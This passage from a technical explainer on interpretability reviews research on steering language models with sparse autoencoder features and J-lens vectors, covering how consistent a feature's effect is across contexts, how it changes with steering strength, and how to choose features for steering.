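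The comparison somewhat favours J-lens vectors, because the answer was the name of the concept and the lens selects vectors that promote that name. A harder test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also made vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a J-lens part and a remainder, as before. Across 90 questions, the J-lens part changed the answer 61% of the time and the remainder 28%. The remainder's success rate was only 6% when the researchers held the J-lens directions at their original values.

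Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model needs enough later layers to turn an abstract concept into an answer, so this kind of steering works less well when few layers remain, although having few layers left may help a feature that only promotes a word. Later layers can interfere with what a researcher adds, but they can also amplify it. In the workspace layers, the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and it amplified SAE features close to J-lens vectors more than other SAE features.

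Only a small fraction of SAE features are close to J-lens vectors. Most of the others represent syntax and similar low-level matters, which may be another reason a randomly chosen feature is unlikely to steer well. The study did not compare steering with SAE features from each group, so we don't yet know whether the J-lens would be a better way to choose features than the output score. The lens also covers only concepts named by a single token.

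Even a J-lens vector controls only part of what the model does with a concept. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question about the passage. The model said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Nearly all of the eight passages tested gave the same result. A user who chose this vector to make the model write French would still have got Spanish, even though the vector promotes the word "French" and changes the model's conclusions about the language.

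## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answers about a passage, but not the language it used to continue the passage. People who steer a model usually want the same effect on every prompt, but an average over many prompts can hide the ones where steering has no effect or the opposite effect.

Steering vectors, which researchers compute from contrasting examples instead of taking them from an SAE, are known to have different effects on different inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many of the less consistent datasets, the vectors pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors made with different types of prompt all worked on average, but 29% to 43% of samples moved in the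 opposite direction. SAE features might be more consistent, since each is supposed to represent a single thing.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

To test this, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, turned off the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. For feature $j$ in context $c$, the change is

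$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = F_c(\hat{x} - f_j\, d_j) - F_c(\hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, $f_j$ is how active the feature is, and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. $F_c$ is the rest of the model, which turns the activations into logits. A negative number for a token means the feature had been raising that token's logit.

The baseline is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ because the two runs then differ only in the feature. With the original activations $x$ as the baseline, the difference between the two inputs would be

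$$(\hat{x} - f_j\, d_j) - x = -f_j\, d_j - (x - \hat{x})$$

The last term is the SAE's reconstruction error, which is unrelated to feature $j$ and could be larger than the feature's own contribution. The disadvantage is that both runs use a slightly inaccurate copy of the model's state.

Removing a feature always changes the activations in the same direction, $-d_j$. If the logits change in different directions in different contexts, the cause must be the later layers or the final rescaling.

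The researchers scale each change to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and calculate the average cosine between pairs of contexts:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\!\left(\Delta_j^{(c_i)}, \Delta_j^{(c_k)}\right)$$

They count an effect as one-directional if $C_j$ is at least 0.80. If $C_j$ is lower, they look for other patterns. An effect is low-dimensional if, for example, between two and eight directions account for at least 90% of the variation, and diffuse if the variation is spread over many directions. Some features match none of these patterns.

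### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected a feature's consistency across contexts to depend on its function. They borrowed two terms from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer to where a value is stored. A value-like feature represents the same information in every context. For example, a feature for Paris is relevant whether the text asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

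They studied Gemma 2 2B after layer 12, about halfway through the model, with three types of SAE that had about 65,000 features each. They found features through five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a series of random words and write the word that followed it |
| Word content | Write the label that the prompt has assigned to certain random words |
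| Invented rules | Complete a rule from the prompt about made-up words, such as "every storpist is a stopin" |
| Translation | Translate a word in the format that the prompt demonstrates |
| City and country | Name the country of a city, such as Paris |

The first three tasks depend on the prompt, the last depends on stored knowledge, and translation depends on both. For the first four, the researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, whatever the answer. Removing nine of these features together lowered accuracy on the word-content task from 100% to 18%, while removing equally active random features lowered it only to 94%.

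For the city task, an automated search looked for features that together could be used to replace one city's country with another's. It selected many more features, including 12,900 in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of its total. It's unlikely that each of these represents something about countries by itself, so "value-like" describes this group only loosely.

### How many effects kept one direction

Among the city features with enough data, hardly any had a one-directional effect. The table leaves out a few features with rarer patterns.

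| City features by SAE type | Features analysed | One-directional | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | No pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

The other tasks yielded far fewer features. The next table adds up the feature counts for the three SAE types, and features that appear in several tasks count more than once.

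| Task | Features selected | One-directional | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | No pattern found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 14 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Word content | 48 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Invented rules | 120 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 89 |
| Translation | 57 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 32 |

None of the 135 features from the ReLU SAE had a one-directional effect, compared with one of 50 from the TopK SAE and two of 54 from the Matryoshka SAE.

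The two groups differ most clearly among the features for which the researchers found a pattern. About 43% of those city features had low-dimensional effects, compared with 4% (3 of 80) of the features from the other tasks. One-directional effects were no more common among the city features (25 of 10,632) than in the other group (3 of 239), though three features are too few for a firm comparison.

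A copying feature can't have a fixed output token because the right token changes with the prompt. For example, a feature might help the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Removing it might lower the logit of "apple" by 3 in the first prompt and the logit of "car" by 3 in the second. Written as changes to ("apple", "car"), these effects are (−3, 0) and (0, −3), which have a cosine of 0 even though the feature did the same job both times. The researchers chose features that are active whatever the answer is, which makes this result more likely because such features are seldom tied to one answer.

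A value-like feature can also fail the test because the measure covers every token in the vocabulary, while a user may care about only a few of them. Suppose removing a "France" feature always lowers "France" by 3, but raises "Japan" by 3 in one prompt and "Spanish" by 3 in another. The changes to ("France", "Japan", "Spanish") are (−3, 3, 0) and (−3, 0, 3). Their cosine is 9/18 = 0.5, well below 0.80, although the feature supported "France" equally in both prompts.

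### From removing features to steering with them

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and influence the model without providing a stable steering direction. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they removed features that were already active. Steering usually amplifies a feature, often in texts where it would be inactive, and the later layers may respond differently to this than to removal.

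They also studied a single middle layer and didn't separate perceptual features from motor ones. In Arad's experiment, output scores were low in the middle layers of the same model, so the sample probably contains few strong motor features. Late motor features should be more consistent, because few layers remain to change their direct effect. The researchers suggest applying their method layer by layer, which could test this.

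The best feature for steering also depends on what the user wants to keep constant. To make a model write "hair", a feature has to make that token more likely in every context. But a feature that controls a drawing, like the one that turned smiles into frowns, has to change different tokens in different contexts, and the same may be true of features for style or language. A copying feature can't make the model write a chosen word, but it might be useful for making the model copy more or less.

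*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents had to find SAE features for given concepts, provides a small example of consistent steering. The researchers tested the agents' features for Portuguese by steering the model on six very different instructions, including a multiplication, a short poem and an explanation of gravity. The feature that three agents had found made the model answer in fluent Portuguese across the instructions. The features chosen by four other agents did not do this on any of the six, even though their activations were correlated with Portuguese.

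In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts, for 300 features in each of four models. He added each feature's decoder vector at the last token of many texts, only some of which activated the feature, and calculated how closely each change in the logits matched the feature's average change.

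Duan then tried to predict which features would be consistent from properties such as their decoder vectors, usual activations and direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, the features he predicted to be best were more consistent on new texts than those he predicted to be worst. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, he found no gain in consistency, though the selected features disturbed other features less. No single property was the best predictor in all four models, so a motor feature's output weights are not a general guide to consistency.

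### One feature at different strengths

A feature's effect can also change with the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually check a label with one feature at one typical strength, which is a single cell of a larger grid. The columns are negative and positive strengths, and the rows are steering with one feature, with several features together, and with a random direction.

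They used three small instruction-tuned models, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model introspective questions, such as what question fascinates it, and gave it unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. They scaled the decoder vector to length 1 and added a multiple of it at every token position. The residual stream had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so they used strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. Duan added only one unit to Gemma, though at a different layer, so his results may not apply to steering at ordinary strengths.

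One Gemma feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison" because it was most active when the model explained that it was only a language model. The researchers used this feature to steer the model while it answered three introspective questions. In the table, word variety compares the share of different words in the steered text with the share in unsteered text.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers written as "we" | Word variety |
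|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 0.36 |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 1 |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0.89 |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 0.51 |

At a strength of −200, the model always wrote as "we", which nothing in the feature's label suggests, and its text was as varied as before. Subtracting the feature also reduced disclaimers, as expected from the label, but at least 61% of the answers at −200 still contained a disclaimer along with the "we" style.

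A Qwen feature with a similar label gave a less clear result. Amplifying it to +500 cut disclaimers from 87.5% of answers to 34.4%, and the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". However, 84 of the 96 answers contained repetitive phrasing, and word variety fell to 0.46.

The label may also have been wrong. The researchers gave the texts that most activated the Qwen feature to two new labellers, both Claude models. The labellers described introspective reflection, which is close to the contemplative style that amplification produced, and neither mentioned disclaimers. A more careful label based on activations might therefore have predicted much of the change.

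Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then searched 50 Qwen features for other switches of style, using a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, and steering with it produced repeated tokens separated by commas. They don't treat this as evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

The Llama results show that testing a feature at only one strength can miss its effect. A feature labelled as encyclopedic writing about AI capabilities never brought its vocabulary into recipes or repair instructions at strengths up to +5. At +10, its vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of the answers, depending on the task, and 83% of the answers had no repetitive phrasing.

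The usual checks for coherence can also mislead. Detectors for consecutive repeated words did not flag some Qwen texts whose word variety was a third of normal. The unsteered model assigned the comma-separated tokens nearly as high a probability as ordinary text, but it assigned the contemplative style a very low one. As with perplexity in Arad's experiment, a check based on predictability tends to favour repetition over a real change of style.

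### Several features together, and random directions

Some effects appear only when several features are subtracted together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at strength 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they subtracted all three at that strength, some recipes kept their layout but contained invented codes and misspelled titles such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the features individually substitutable but jointly necessary, meaning that the model can do without any one of them but not all three at once.

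Three vectors together are also a bigger push than one. The cosines between the decoder vectors are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At strength 500, the three features together move the residual stream by about 956 units, nearly as far as one feature at strength 1,000. To test whether the direction of the push mattered or only its size, the researchers also steered with 50 random directions at strength 1,000. All these conditions made the residual stream about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned it by the same angle (cosine of 0.64 with the original). As a further control, they subtracted five other sets of three features that were active on ordinary tasks.

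| What they added to Qwen | Strength | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three chosen features | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.3%) |
| Five other sets of three features | −500 | 0 of 360 |

Random directions of the same size almost never produced the codes, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain them. But the random directions did reduce word variety to 0.65, exactly as the philosophy feature did. Showing that a chosen feature caused a change in the text therefore requires a comparison with a random direction of the same size.

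The evidence that the three features are "necessary" is weaker. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount whether or not the features were active, and the features they chose are more active on introspective answers than on recipes. So on a soup recipe, the intervention may push the model into an unfamiliar state instead of removing something it was using. Setting the three activations to zero would be a better test.

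The joint effect also replicated only in part. In Llama, subtracting three features made 20.8% of the answers to ordinary tasks degenerate, but subtracting one feature at a matching strength made 12.5% degenerate, and the margins of error overlap widely. In Gemma, adding three features at strength 200 made 58.3% of such answers degenerate. Adding one feature made none degenerate at 200 and 38.9% at 400, but the researchers did not test it at the matching strength of about 345.

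The damage also varied with the prompt. In Qwen, the codes appeared in four of 12 recipes and two of 12 sets of instructions for changing a tyre. They appeared in none of the 12 explanations of a car engine, which repeated phrases instead.

### Choosing features with more than one prompt

Arad and colleagues calculate their output score from one neutral prompt at one high steering strength. The score is a useful first filter, but it may be misleading for a feature that needs a particular context or a lower strength.

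Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show how much steering strength matters in *Look Before You Steer*. They steered with 100 features from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, all of which had passed a filter modelled on the output score. For each feature, they looked for the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

| Lowest strength that was enough | Features |
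|---|---|
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 |
| None up to 20 | 12 |

A test at strength 2 would have found fewer than a quarter of the features, and a test at strength 5 would probably have found most of them. These strengths are uncertain because the keyword search used to count refusals caught only 57.5% of refusals. Khan and colleagues also averaged over prompts, so a rise of ten points could mean that the responses to only ten of every 100 prompts changed.

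Testing each feature on several prompts would reduce the errors that come from using only one. If a good feature works on 70% of prompts and a poor one on 20%, a test with one random prompt rejects the good feature 30% of the time and accepts the poor one 20% of the time. With nine independent prompts and a majority rule, these errors fall to about 10% and 2%. At six seconds per output score, nine prompts at three strengths would take under three minutes per feature, which is practical for a shortlist but not for a whole SAE.

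Some evidence suggests that testing features in several texts helps. Liu and colleagues had a judge model choose features using descriptions of both their inputs and their effects in several texts. On 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the steering score, averaged over different degrees of filtering, was 23.2% higher with their method than with no selection and 30.5% higher than with selection by output score. Selection by output score therefore did about 6% worse than no selection. The two selection methods differ in more than the number of texts, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra texts alone.

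In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a language model that described steering effects across several groups of prompts tended to invent a separate explanation for each group. The researchers therefore told it to look for one effect across all groups, and allowed for the effect to be absent in some of them.

As of October 2026, no study seems to have reported how much a feature's output score varies from prompt to prompt, or whether it varies less for motor features than for perceptual ones. If motor features act mainly through their direct effect on the logits, their scores should vary less, which would be a reason to prefer them even when the average effect is the same.
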